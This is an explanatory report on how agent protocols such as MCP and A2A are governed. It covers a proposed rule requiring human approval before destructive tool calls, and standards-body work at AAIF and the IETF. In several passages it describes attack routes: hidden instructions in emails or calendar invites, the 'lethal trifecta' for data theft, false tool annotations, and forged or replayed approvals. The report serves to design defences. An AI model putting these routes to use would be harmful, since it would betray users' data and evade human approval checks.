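# Open Foundations and Standards Bodies as Rule-Makers for AI Agent Protocols

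## What agent protocols do and who looks after them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions through other systems, with some freedom to choose the steps. An agent that books a trip may need to search an airline's listings and then charge a card, using systems run by different companies. Agent protocols are shared rules for the format and order of the messages that agents and other systems exchange. Two matter most at the end of 2026. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, covers how agents find and call tools and data sources. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, covers how agents find one another and hand over tasks. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a fund under the non-profit Linux Foundation, now hosts both.

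Before MCP, each pairing of an agent with a tool could need its own connection code. Now the same few message types carry tool calls for products from most of the large AI companies, which makes the protocol's text an attractive place to put a safety rule. Suppose someone wants the protocol to require that software acting for a user get a person's approval before it calls a tool marked as destructive. What this "confirmation rule" could achieve depends on which messages the systems exchange and which steps those messages don't show.

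### A tool call in MCP

MCP divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application the user interacts with, such as a chat assistant or a code editor. It runs one or more clients, each connected to exactly one server, and the server offers the tools. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host enforces consent requirements and keeps the full conversation, so that a server receives only the context it needs.

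Suppose a user asks an assistant to clear last year's draft invoices out of a shared folder. The client first sends the folder's server a `tools/list` request. The server returns a list of its tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts. An entry may also include annotations, which are optional labels about how the tool behaves, such as "destructive". The model picks a tool, perhaps `delete_file`, and supplies the arguments. The client then sends the tool's name and arguments to the server in a `tools/call` request. The server runs the tool and returns a result, usually text plus an error flag. The client passes the result to the model, which either answers the user or picks another tool.

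Until this summer, a client had to open with a handshake, and a server could then tie later requests to a session. The current specification, released on 28 July, dropped both the handshake and the session (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Every request now carries its own protocol version and a list of what the client can do, so any copy of a server can answer it. Over the web, the tool's name also travels in a header, so a company's gateway can block a call to `delete_file` without reading the body of the message.

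The approval required by the confirmation rule would come after the model chooses a tool and before the `tools/call` request. The host handles this step without sending the server a message, so the server receives the same request whether or not a person approved it.

A server can also answer a call with a result of the type `input_required`, which states what the server still needs. The client then repeats the call with the answers attached. Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase, quoted in the July release post, wants to use this to check with the user before running a query that would delete data. But this check happens only if the server's developer adds it, and the user's answer still reaches the server through the client.

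### A task in A2A

Now suppose the assistant hands the job of deleting the invoices to an agent that a bookkeeping firm runs. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a builder's guide on AAIF's site, reduces the protocol to four objects: the agent card, the task, the message and the artifact.

The agent card is a file at a fixed location on the firm's domain. It contains the agent's name, its skills, instructions for authenticating and the available connection methods in order of preference. The assistant uses the first method it supports to send a message. If the request takes little work, the firm's agent may reply with a message, and the exchange ends there. Otherwise the firm's agent opens a task with an identifier. The task moves from "submitted" to "working", may pause because it needs input or authentication, and ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The assistant can follow progress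 by asking at intervals, by keeping a connection open for status updates, or by registering an address where the firm's agent posts them. The task's output, such as a report on the deleted files, comes back as an artifact.

A2A treats the remote agent as opaque, which, as Ghumare stresses, means the requesting side can't see its tools, memory, model or plan. The assistant would see "working" and then "completed", while the firm's agent made its own MCP calls in between. This makes the confirmation rule awkward to apply, because after the handover the client that calls `delete_file` belongs to the bookkeeping firm, and the user who cares about the invoices is connected to it only through A2A. The firm's agent could pause and send back a request for approval, but only if the firm's developers built it that way.

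### Why implementers follow a specification

A protocol's specification states its rules. Much of the text is explanation, and the sentences that bind implementers are called normative requirements. By convention, these use capitalized keywords. MUST allows no exceptions, while SHOULD allows an exception for a good reason. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) uses both. A server that supports tools MUST declare that it does, and a client MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Human approval is recommended but not required. There SHOULD always be a person able to deny a tool call, and applications SHOULD show confirmation prompts. According to the same page, the protocol does not mandate any particular way of interacting with the user. The confirmation rule would therefore make existing advice mandatory for one class of tools.

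Conformance means that an implementation does what the specification requires. Software sometimes checks this automatically. Version 0.3 of A2A had a rule about the order of updates in a stream, but servers tolerated agents that broke it. Under version 1.0, an agent that sends a status update before the task triggers an error. A missing approval prompt triggers no error, because approval prompts are never part of the messages.

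No law requires developers to follow an agent protocol. In *From TCP/IP to MCP*, which compares agent protocols with those of the early internet, Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) point out that third parties remain free to deviate from the specification. Developers keep to it because of a network effect, in which each new adopter gains more from a protocol the more others use it. If a developer invents a private format for tool calls, no popular assistant can call the tool. OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025 even though a direct competitor had written it. By then the protocol was becoming a de facto standard, one established by wide use without formal approval. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that whoever defines the specification has considerable power over everyone who builds on it, despite having no formal authority.

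That power is uneven, though, because network effects only push developers to follow the rules that an exchange depends on. A malformed call fails, so its developer soon fixes it. But a client that skips the approval prompt works as well as one that shows it, and perhaps a little faster, so network effects give developers no reason to follow the confirmation rule. Safety requirements in a protocol often have this weakness, and developers need some other reason to follow them.

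Protocols are called a "governance layer" because they contain rules that apply at the interface between systems. The same approval requirement could come from elsewhere. A developer could train a model to ask before it deletes anything, which would affect that model wherever it runs. A platform could require approval prompts for any app listed in its directory, and a legislature could require them by law. The main appeal of a protocol rule is that it applies across models and companies, but it works through the messages systems exchange and relies on implementers being willing to follow whatever those messages don't cover.

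### Three kinds of body

Organisations that write technical rules differ in who can be a member. In the oldest kind, each member represents a country. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency that governments join by treaty, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) admits one national standards organisation per country. The ITU has begun work on standards specifically for AI agents.

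In the second kind, people or organisations take part directly. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which looks after most of the internet's core protocols, is open to any individual. It has no national delegations and gives governments no formal role. Its unofficial creed, from a 1992 speech by the computer scientist David Clark, is "rough consensus and running code". The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards such as CSS, the language for styling pages, is a membership body for organisations.

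The third kind is the open-source foundation, here the Linux Foundation. It holds a project's trademark, money and charter, while the project's maintainers, who can accept or refuse changes, decide what the specification contains. Bucknall and colleagues, using an earlier author's taxonomy, class both the IETF and AAIF as industry-led consortia without government recognition. For someone proposing a rule, the practical difference is that a standards body mainly produces documents and leaves the software to others, whereas MCP's maintainers published the July specification and updated software kits in four programming languages on the same day.

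Official backing has not always decided which body's protocol wins. In the 1980s ISO and the ITU's predecessor committee developed Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a rival to the internet's protocols. The European Community, national telephone administrations and large vendors including IBM endorsed it. The committees aimed to complete the specifications before anyone implemented them, and reconciling so many interests made the result very complex. Universities were already running TCP/IP, the protocol pair that carries internet traffic. By the early 1990s many of the ISO committees were coordinating their work on OSI by email over TCP/IP. Agent protocols have so far followed the TCP/IP pattern, but much faster and with funding from companies rather than the US Department of Defense, which funded the early internet.

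### From company projects to a shared foundation

MCP and A2A each began inside one company. Anthropic released MCP as open source in November 2024, and Google released A2A in April 2025. On 23 June 2025 the Linux Foundation (2025) announced that it had taken on A2A, with Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow among the project's backers. A2A's most obvious competitor was the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), another way for agents to talk to each other, which IBM published in March 2025 and merged into A2A that August.

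MCP stayed with Anthropic until 9 December 2025, when the Linux Foundation launched AAIF with three projects: MCP, an agent called goose from the payments company Block, and OpenAI's AGENTS.md (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). The announcement listed 49 member organisations. A2A was at first hosted elsewhere in the Linux Foundation, and its maintainers froze the first stable version on 12 March 2026. It joined AAIF on 17 August 2026. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported the move, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) confirmed it the same day.

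The fund has grown quickly. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) counted 305 member organisations on 22 October 2026, with the US standards agency NIST and the browser maker Mozilla among the newest. Four more projects joined that day, and the foundation's *Projects* page now lists ten.

| Project | What it is |
|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Protocol between agents and tools or data |
| Agent2Agent | Protocol between agents |
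| Open Responses | Shared format for requests to AI models from different providers |
| Agent Skills | Format for packaging expertise that agents can load |
| AGENTS.md | Format for instructions to coding agents |
| goose | An open-source agent |
| agentgateway | Gateway that connects agents with models, tools and other systems |
| Agent Router | Gateway through which companies manage access to models and MCP tools |
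| OpenEnv | Environments for training agents |
| OpenSandbox | Platform for running AI applications in isolation |

The confirmation rule fits best in MCP, the first project on the list, because MCP defines the form of a tool call. The two gateways offer a different opportunity, since they are running software that calls pass through and an operator can set policy there.

### How widely the protocols are in use

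MCP's most quoted statistic is downloads of its software development kits (SDKs), the code libraries programmers use to build clients and servers. On 25 November 2026, Faisal's *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (2026) relayed Anthropic's figure of more than 700 million a month, up from roughly 90 million a year earlier. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) had put the number above 400 million in late July. Download counts overstate use, because automated systems fetch the same package again each time they rebuild a program. Actual calls are better evidence, and they have grown even faster. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 were 98 times their January level.

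Nobody has a firm count of servers. AAIF said in its launch announcement that more than 10,000 had been published, while a survey cited by Bucknall and colleagues found over 70,000 potential servers by February 2026. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) reported in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, on the project's second anniversary, that it had had more than 2,500 individual contributors.

The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026) reported that more than 150 organisations supported A2A in April, up from about 50 a year before, and AAIF gave the same number in August. Support is a looser measure than use, because an organisation can back a protocol long before its products depend on it, but some deployments are large. Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia, the assistant in its HarmonyOS operating system, and the agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is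 connecting to Celia and to assistants on Android phones the same way, so that users can send messages or start video calls through the assistant. This exchange requires dual authorisation.

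## Which safety rules a protocol can carry

Anyone drafting a safety rule for a protocol should first ask whether the other party to an exchange, or an auditor reading the messages later, could detect a violation. MCP's rule that every request must state its protocol version passes this test. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires servers to reject a request that omits the version, so a client that breaks the rule gets an error instead of a result. The simplest form of the confirmation rule fails the test because the request doesn't show whether anyone approved it.

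A rule can pass the test and still provide less assurance than its author hoped. Clients should normally include their name with each request, and a server can check that it's there. But the protocol doesn't verify the name, and the same overview advises implementers not to rely on it for security decisions. So it also helps to ask what would stop someone from putting false information in any given message field.

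### Message content, conduct and aims

Protocols are best at rules about the content of messages, and several safety measures are rules of this kind. The most familiar concern identity and permissions. When the Model Context Protocol (MCP) runs over the web, implementations SHOULD follow its authorisation framework, in which each request carries credentials that the server can check. MCP also lets the server tailor its list of tools to those credentials, so an assistant with read-only access to the invoice folder need not be sent the entry for `delete_file`.

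However, the framework doesn't define what each role in a company may do. The AI consultancy IntuitionLabs quotes a May 2026 information sheet in which the US National Security Agency criticised MCP for having no way to exchange role-based permissions when a connection starts. Two organisations can therefore both follow MCP but enforce incompatible access rules.

Revocation works fairly well, because every request now includes credentials. If the user cancels the assistant's access halfway through the invoices, the server can refuse the next call, but it can't restore files it has already deleted.

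Logging rules are harder for a protocol to carry. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July release documents a common way to attach trace identifiers to requests, which helps an investigator match several companies' logs of the same job. But each log stays with the company that wrote it, which can edit or lose it. Auditors can compare the client's log with the server's if they have both, but otherwise they have to trust the company that kept the one they have.

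Refusing a harmful request and asking a person for approval both happen outside the protocol's messages, so the party at the other end of the connection gets no evidence of either. IETF participants have debated whether to leave agent behaviour out of protocol work altogether.

A protocol is even less able to check a model's aims. A model trying to help its user and a model trying to do damage can send the same valid request to delete a file. A well-meaning model may also send a valid request on an attacker's behalf, because language models can't reliably distinguish a user's instructions from ones the attacker has hidden in an email or a web page.

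### What the MCP specification requires

The July specification covers consent and approval on other pages as well as the one about tools. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) sets rules for servers that ask the user a question, either through a form in the client or by sending the user to a web page. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) covers the exchange that carries the question and the answer. In that exchange, the server may send the client text called the request state, which the client must return unchanged when it repeats the call.

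| Requirement | Who must act | Force | Can the other side tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user to confirm sensitive operations | Client | SHOULD | No |
| Show the user a tool's inputs before calling the server | Client | SHOULD | No |
| Log tool use for audit | Client | SHOULD | No |
| Treat annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted | Client | MUST | No |
| Get the user's consent before opening a web address from a server | Client | MUST | No |
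| Never request passwords or payment credentials through a form | Server | MUST | Yes, from the form |
| Control access to tools | Server | MUST | Partly, by trying a forbidden call |
| Reject altered request state if it affects authorisation | Server | MUST | Partly, by sending altered state |
| Reject requests that lack required fields | Server | MUST | Yes, from the response |

The specification's choice between MUST and SHOULD doesn't depend on whether the other side can check compliance. A server can't see whether a client got consent before opening a web address, yet the specification makes that consent mandatory. The maintainers could also have made confirmation mandatory for destructive tools, and someone proposing that rule can cite the web-address rule as a precedent. It is a precedent only for strong wording, because a client that ignores the web-address rule gets no error either.

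Under the definitions on the overview page of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) draft that preceded the July release, key words such as "must" are binding only when they appear in capitals. The page says that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this "must" is in lower case, so the sentence is not binding. If it were, it would be broader than the confirmation rule, since it would cover reading a file as well as deleting one. The maintainers also concede there that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". They do use capitals when they say that implementers SHOULD build robust consent flows into their applications.

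An Internet-Draft on the IETF's document server errs in the other direction by asserting that MCP has no normative security requirements. The tools page alone has four for servers, which MUST validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs.

### Authentication, signed cards and extensions in A2A

A2A's safety features, such as the authentication instructions on the agent card, mostly apply where one company's agent connects to another's. In the second part of the builder's guide, Ghumare explains that A2A's three connection methods must be functionally equivalent. A new safety field would therefore have to work in all three.

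An agent card can also carry a digital signature, a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The signature lets the assistant confirm that the bookkeeping firm issued the card and that nobody altered it on the way. Signing is optional, and a valid signature doesn't show that the card is accurate. The signature would still be valid if the card advertised a skill called "archive invoices" and the agent deleted the invoices instead.

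Extensions are the most promising place for a new rule. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) reports that an A2A extension can add data, requirements, methods and new task states. The four official examples are Secure Passport, Timestamp, Traceability and the Agent Gateway Protocol. Traceability gives related requests a common identifier, but it doesn't define a log that would reveal tampering.

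An extension for the confirmation rule could make a task pause until the assistant returned the user's approval. The extension would apply only between agents that had adopted it. Because A2A hides the remote agent's tool calls, the assistant couldn't tell from the pause whether the firm's agent had already deleted the files.

### What "marked as destructive" means

MCP servers have been able to mark whether a tool is destructive since March 2025, using an annotation called `destructiveHint`. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for C# programmers, defines the hint's values. "True" means the tool can make destructive changes, and "false" means it only adds things. If the server leaves the hint out, clients should assume "true".

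That default makes the confirmation rule hard to draft. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported on its blog in March that many servers have no annotations and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the cautious default. If the rule covered only explicitly marked tools, a server's developer could avoid it by leaving tools unmarked. If it also covered unmarked tools, it would trigger prompts for many harmless ones, and people who see prompts all day are likely to start approving them unread. According to the same post, developers of autonomous agents already regard confirmations as friction.

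A false annotation is a worse problem. The folder's server could label `delete_file` as read-only and delete the invoices anyway. When the maintainers first reviewed annotations, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use one it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The maintainers decided to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. In practice, most clients trust any server the user has chosen to install.

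The rule could reduce the damage by treating labels that add a prompt differently from labels that remove one. A client loses little by believing a label that adds a prompt, whoever wrote it. But a false label that removes a prompt is dangerous, so the client should act on such a label only if it has an independent reason to trust the server.

### Three versions of the confirmation rule

The weakest form of safety rule is advice, which is roughly what MCP has now. Advice gives developers a default to copy and customers something to ask suppliers about, but it produces no evidence that anyone followed it. If an agent deletes the wrong invoices, the server's log will contain a valid call to `delete_file`, and only the client's own records could show whether a confirmation prompt appeared.

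A stronger version would add a required field to each call to a destructive tool, stating that a person had approved the call, and the server would reject calls without it. MCP already has most of the mechanisms this needs. Servers reject incomplete requests, and a server that needs a feature the client hasn't declared must return an error listing what is missing. A server can also get something similar without a protocol change by sending the user a form and waiting for the client to return "accept", "decline" or "cancel".

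The field proves only that the client's software reported an approval. A developer could satisfy the rule by writing "approved" into the code once, and the server would then accept every call. Even so, a developer who skips the prompt now has to make the client send a false approval, where before it could send nothing. If the request also carries credentials, the server's log links that false approval to an account.

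The field can also fail when everyone is honest. For example, a user might approve deleting twelve drafts, and the model might then change the call's arguments to cover the whole folder. To prevent this, the approval should include a digest, a short value computed from the call's arguments that changes if they change. MCP already recommends a digest for request state, along with the caller's identity and a short expiry time.

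If the field were part of the core protocol, it would bind everyone who claims to follow MCP. But since July the maintainers have preferred to put added features in optional extensions, which apply only if both sides support them. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* presents this as a way to keep the core small. A client developer who disliked prompts could leave out an extension containing this field, though a server could then be set to refuse to run destructive tools for that client.

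The strongest version is a signed approval that the server checks. The user would give it on something that the client doesn't control, such as a phone or a web page. MCP comes close with the form of elicitation that sends the user to a web page, which its designers intended for passwords, payments and other sensitive operations. For the invoices, it could work like this:

1. The client calls `delete_file`. The server deletes nothing and returns a web address, together with protected request state that describes the call.
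2. The client shows the user the full address and asks for consent to open it. It must open the page in a way that keeps both the client and the model from reading what the user sees or types.
3. The user logs in. The server checks that this is the person whose assistant made the call, lists the files and asks for approval.
4. The client repeats the call and returns the state. The server checks that the state is intact, current and matched to this call, finds the approval in its own records, and deletes the files.

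The client sends an "accept", but this means only that the user agreed to open the page. The approval itself goes straight from the user to the server and shows that someone logged in as the user approved this particular deletion. An outside auditor would still have to trust the server's record of that approval. If the user's phone signed the digest of the call with a key that neither company held, the auditor could check the approval without trusting either company.

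Signed approval has its own weaknesses. An attacker might trick another customer of the same server into opening the link and approving the request, so MCP requires the server to verify who opened the page. Someone might also reuse an old approval. Expiry times reduce that risk, but the server itself has to enforce any rule that an approval works only once. An agent that can operate the user's browser might click the approve button without the user. Many MCP servers run on the user's computer with no login, so they would have no account to check the approval against.

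*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft from August, proposes signatures for MCP messages and tool definitions. A signed definition would reveal whether someone had altered the label on `delete_file` after its author signed it, but not whether the label was correct. A message signed with an agent's key also doesn't show that a person approved anything.

None of the three versions protects against a dishonest server. Even with signed approvals, the same server labels the tool and checks the approval, so it can skip both steps. In the invoice example, the server already has access to the files and could delete them without receiving a call. Signed approval protects an honest server, and the people whose data it keeps, from a careless or hijacked client.

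### Scoring the protocols on governance

Kang and Diponegoro tried to measure how much governance the existing protocols contain. They scored five protocols, as they stood in June 2026, on six functions: membership, deliberation, voting, preservation of dissent, escalation to a human, and audit. A protocol earned two points for each function its specification fully defined and one for each it partially covered, so the maximum was 12.

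| Protocol | Score out of 12 | Functions with partial coverage |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | 1 | Audit |
| A2A | 1 | Membership |
| ACP | 2 | Membership, deliberation |
| ANP | 0 | None |
| ERC-8004 | 2 | Membership, audit |

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) routes messages between agents. ERC-8004 is a draft standard for registries on the Ethereum blockchain that record agents' identities and reputations. None of the five protocols fully covered any function, and all scored zero on voting, dissent and escalation to humans.

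The scale measures something narrower than safety, so the totals are less alarming than they look. Kang and Diponegoro built it for groups of agents that make decisions together, such as five agents deciding whether a system's design meets compliance requirements. Voting and preserving dissent have no role when one user asks one assistant to delete some files. Even if MCP required a signed approval for every destructive call, it could gain points only for escalation and audit, so it still couldn't score above 4.

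Some individual scores are also open to question. Kang and Diponegoro did the scoring themselves, reported no check by an independent rater, and acknowledged that "partial" involves judgement. They define human escalation as conditions and mechanisms for passing decisions to a human authority, and they give partial credit for covering part of a definition. MCP's elicitation feature provides a mechanism without the conditions, so it ought to earn MCP a point. They gave it none, reasoning that asking a user for input isn't the same as escalating a group's decision.

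They also examined the November 2025 version of MCP, which scored one point, for audit. That point rested partly on sessions, which the July release removed. That release also documented the trace identifiers, so an updated score might well be the same, but for different reasons. ACP has its own row, although it had merged into A2A the previous August.

Their distinction between gaps that an extension could fill and gaps that need a new layer is more reliable than the totals. They judged that A2A's extension mechanism could carry all six functions, but found that nobody had proposed an extension for any of them. MCP was a poor fit because agents that govern themselves as a group would each have to act as client and server at once. The confirmation rule doesn't have that problem because it needs only one user, one client and one server.

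### Protocol rules or controls at the endpoints

Chan, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2025) make the general case for shared safety rules in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. They define infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols, outside the agents themselves, that influence how agents interact with the world. It should make it possible to trace an action to a particular agent or user, and to detect and remedy harm. They argue that however carefully a developer trains its model, the training doesn't assure a bank that a person will be accountable if a user tells the model to do something illegal. The operator of the invoice server also lacks this assurance, because it can't see the assistant's training or the settings in its host application.

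Another argument is that safety rules are easier to add while a protocol is young. Bucknall and colleagues describe how the early internet's designers worked in a small community whose members trusted one another, and gave security a low priority. TCP/IP had no way to verify the stated source of a packet, so an attacker could impersonate a trusted machine. Later fixes had to coexist with older software, and the first organisations to adopt them gained little until others followed. MCP is young enough for its maintainers to make breaking changes, as they did in July. But they have now committed to waiting at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, so an unsafe feature will take longer to remove than it would have a year ago.

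MCP's own maintainers have made part of the case for leaving safety to the endpoints, the software at each end of the connection. In their March post on annotations, they advised client developers to rely for guarantees on firm controls, such as limits on network access and sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach. A sandbox that blocks deletion works whatever label the tool has. It can also cover actions that never pass through the protocol. Many coding agents, for example, can delete a file by running a command directly on the user's computer. This involves no MCP call, so the confirmation rule wouldn't apply.

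Endpoints also have information that is missing from the messages to any one server. The programmer Simon Willison uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An attacker who controls the untrusted content can then steal the data. Each ability may come from a different server, and each server receives only its own calls. The host handles all of them, so it can require approval when the combination becomes dangerous. The Model Context Protocol project cites a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar invitation, a calendar server and a tool that runs code. A rule based only on whether each tool was destructive could have missed the danger.

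Endpoint controls depend on every developer getting them right, and nobody on the other side can check. The security company Akamai credits the July release with ending several old risks, including session hijacking, but warns that critical security boundaries are now entirely the developers' responsibility. Akamai sells products for that problem, but the concern is reasonable, because the user whose invoices have gone to the bookkeeping firm can't inspect the firm's sandbox.

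For the confirmation rule, the choice depends on who needs protection from whom. The operator of a server with valuable data has good reason to require evidence of approval, which the protocol can carry. A user worried about a dishonest server, or about an agent that can run its own commands, needs limits on what the software can reach. For the invoices, the simplest safeguard may be to give the assistant an account that can't delete files unless the user grants permission for a particular job. MCP already carries the credentials, so this needs no new protocol rule, but the server must enforce their limits.

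## Which body works on what

No single body controls everything the confirmation rule depends on. Only MCP's maintainers, who work under AAIF, can change what the MCP specification requires of clients and servers. But a signed approval also needs a login and a key on the user's phone, and other organisations write the rules for those. Someone proposing the confirmation rule therefore has to decide which part to take to which body.

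| Body | Agent work | Who can take part | Pace | Whose software would change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAIF | MCP, A2A and eight other projects | Anyone can propose, maintainers decide | Months | Agent applications, tool servers, gateways |
| IETF | Discovery, authorisation and software identity, with sessions and audit under discussion | Any individual | Usually years | Login services and web servers, and agents if their developers choose |
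| W3C | Community groups on agent protocols and vocabulary | Anyone in community groups, mainly member organisations in working groups | Months for a report, years for a standard | Browsers and websites |
| FIDO Alliance | Proof of a user's intent, AP2 payments | Member organisations | Has a head start from AP2's existing text | Phones, browsers, payment apps |
| OpenID Foundation | Identity and login for agents | Members, and others who sign a contribution agreement | Usually years | Login services and the apps that rely on them |
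| ITU | Agents in telecoms networks | Governments and member companies | Usually years | Telecoms operators' systems |
| ISO/IEC | AI terminology, risk and management | Experts chosen by national standards bodies | About three years | Usually none directly |

These bodies overlap less than their announcements suggest. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) found little direct duplication between the two organisations. Several groups with AI in their descriptions have narrow jobs. The IETF's AIPREF group, for example, is developing a way for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content. The IETF's Web Bot Auth group, announced in October 2025 (IESG, *WG Action*, 2025), works on how websites can authenticate bots. Both groups' work is too narrow to include the confirmation rule.

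### AAIF and the boundary of MCP

A change agreed at AAIF reaches the assistants and tool servers that exchange `tools/call` requests, the most important software here, because they already follow MCP. The charter of MCP's Agents Working Group limits the group to behaviour at the points where MCP systems meet. It excludes the internals of hosts and servers, including how an agent plans, what it remembers and which model it uses.

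Approval prompts happen inside the host, so a proposal that only requires a prompt could be dismissed as an implementation detail. A good answer to that objection is that the tools page already gives advice on prompts. A proposal for a field that the server checks avoids the objection, because the field passes from the host to the server.

### How the IETF came to agents

The IETF writes its specifications in working groups, each with a charter that defines its job. People who want a new group usually hold a "birds of a feather" session (BoF) first, to find out whether the problem is clear and whether enough people will work on it.

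Agents became a topic at the IETF through informal side meetings in Madrid and Montreal in 2025. The Montreal meeting had 125 people in the room and about as many online, according to *Agentic AI communications* (2026), an IETF blog post by one of the meeting's two organisers. That organiser wanted a person to confirm any payment an agent makes, but also wondered whether standardising these confirmation prompts would wear users out.

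The first formal session, called catalist, took place in Shenzhen on 18 March 2026. According to Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*, its purpose was to summarise the work under way inside and outside the IETF and identify what the IETF could take on. It was never meant to form a group. Jennings (2026), in *AI Protocols*, proposed a future group to cover four subjects: invoking services, agent sessions, tightly limited access tokens, and "Human in the Loop". Wang (2026), in *DMSC (Dynamic Multi-agent Secured Collaboration)*, presented a separate plan for agents that collaborate through gateways. Its backers included people from Huawei, Alibaba, China Telecom, ZTE and IBM.

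Jennings's proposal grew into Agent Communication Protocols, or agentproto. *Agent Communication Protocols* (Krishnan, 2026), the request for a BoF, listed nine proponents, seven of whom worked for Cisco, Huawei, Nokia or China Mobile. Those companies mainly build or run networks, while most of the assistants that call MCP tools come from other firms. This became a problem when people asked who would use the result.

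*Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026), the IETF's slides for the session, contains the draft charter. The group would write a session protocol to maintain long interactions among agents and tools through interruptions and lost connections. It would also write a "framework" describing how that protocol fits with existing protocols for identity, security and transport.

The draft allowed more work on the confirmation rule than its list of exclusions suggests. It excluded the behavioural security of agents, such as preventing a model from hallucinating, but made an exception for limiting the damage through "protocol-level user confirmation". The framework would also include a way to request confirmation before an agent performs an operation, though the appearance of the prompt was out of scope.

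### The vote in Vienna

The IETF recorded 368 attendees at the BoF in Vienna on 23 July 2026. Near the end, the chairs asked for shows of hands. The results below are from the IETF's draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), which one of the chairs compiled with an AI agent from the note-takers' record and the chat.

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
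| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a group form, with a charter based on this draft? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Will you help write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
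| Will you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

These results were not binding. The chairs still had to confirm them on a mailing list, and only the IETF's steering group can approve a charter. Some of the press wrongly treated the charter as approved. A week later, Hayes (2026), in *IETF Bets on Agent Interoperability*, reported that the working group had been "chartered with strong consensus".

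Attendees favored forming a group by three to one but rejected its proposed scope by a slightly larger margin. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, who had presented for the proponents, warned against reading "is it correct" as "is it complete". But many speakers wanted less in the charter. Brian Trammell asked for the smallest set of primitives that would make the new parts work. Ted Hardie suggested describing the job as passing context between parties who don't fully trust each other.

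More than three times as many people offered to write or review drafts as offered to implement them, which is the most worrying of the answers for anyone who cares how widely the work is used.

### Objections to agentproto

Altanai Bisht objected to excluding behavioural security entirely. Bisht wanted the protocol to carry audit signals that would help an application detect misuse, such as a fake call, but didn't expect it to solve deepfakes. The confirmation rule similarly aims to produce evidence that something outside the model can check, without changing the model's judgement.

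Authorisation drew more objections. The proponents planned to leave it to the working group for OAuth, the protocol that lets a user give one application limited access to an account held with another. Suresh Krishnan of Cisco, one of the proponents, said that policy on what an agent may do belonged there. Earlier in the session, Kathleen Moriarty had written in the chat that OAuth had turned out not to fit. Stephen Farrell thought the authorisation data that agents would pass along was very complicated, and that nobody had demonstrated a safe way to handle it. He preferred to wait until others had a proof of concept, and then decide which gaps to fill.

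Santosh Pallagatti asked what would motivate the MCP and A2A communities, which already handle sessions and context at scale, to rebuild on an IETF layer. Parisa Foroughi pointed out that A2A already has an identifier for agents working towards the same objective. Maxwell Gerber noted that MCP's maintainers were about to remove sessions, which they did five days later. Jonathan Rosenberg, another proponent, argued that MCP's difficulties with sessions proved the need for a better protocol. His argument is less persuasive because MCP's maintainers redesigned their protocol to work without sessions instead of looking for a better one.

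There was some cooperation. Dapeng Liu of Alibaba reported that someone from MCP had submitted an edit to the charter. Hardie thought his narrower description would reassure MCP and A2A developers that nobody meant to replace their protocols.

Most of the charter's text on confirmation is in the framework, which Farrell suggested dropping and Arnaud Taddei opposed. Trammell would have kept the framework only as a reference for terminology. Supporters of the confirmation rule would need to get the text into another part of the charter or risk losing it when the scope shrinks.

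### What the IETF had done by November

Agentproto's status at the next meeting, IETF 127 in San Francisco in November, is unclear. The charter of DAWN, the new group on agent discovery, names agentproto among the groups it will coordinate with, and a San Francisco agenda lists agentproto as related work. Neither is evidence that agentproto's own charter has been approved. Anyone planning to take the confirmation rule to agentproto should first check whether it has an approved charter, and then whether that charter still covers confirmation.

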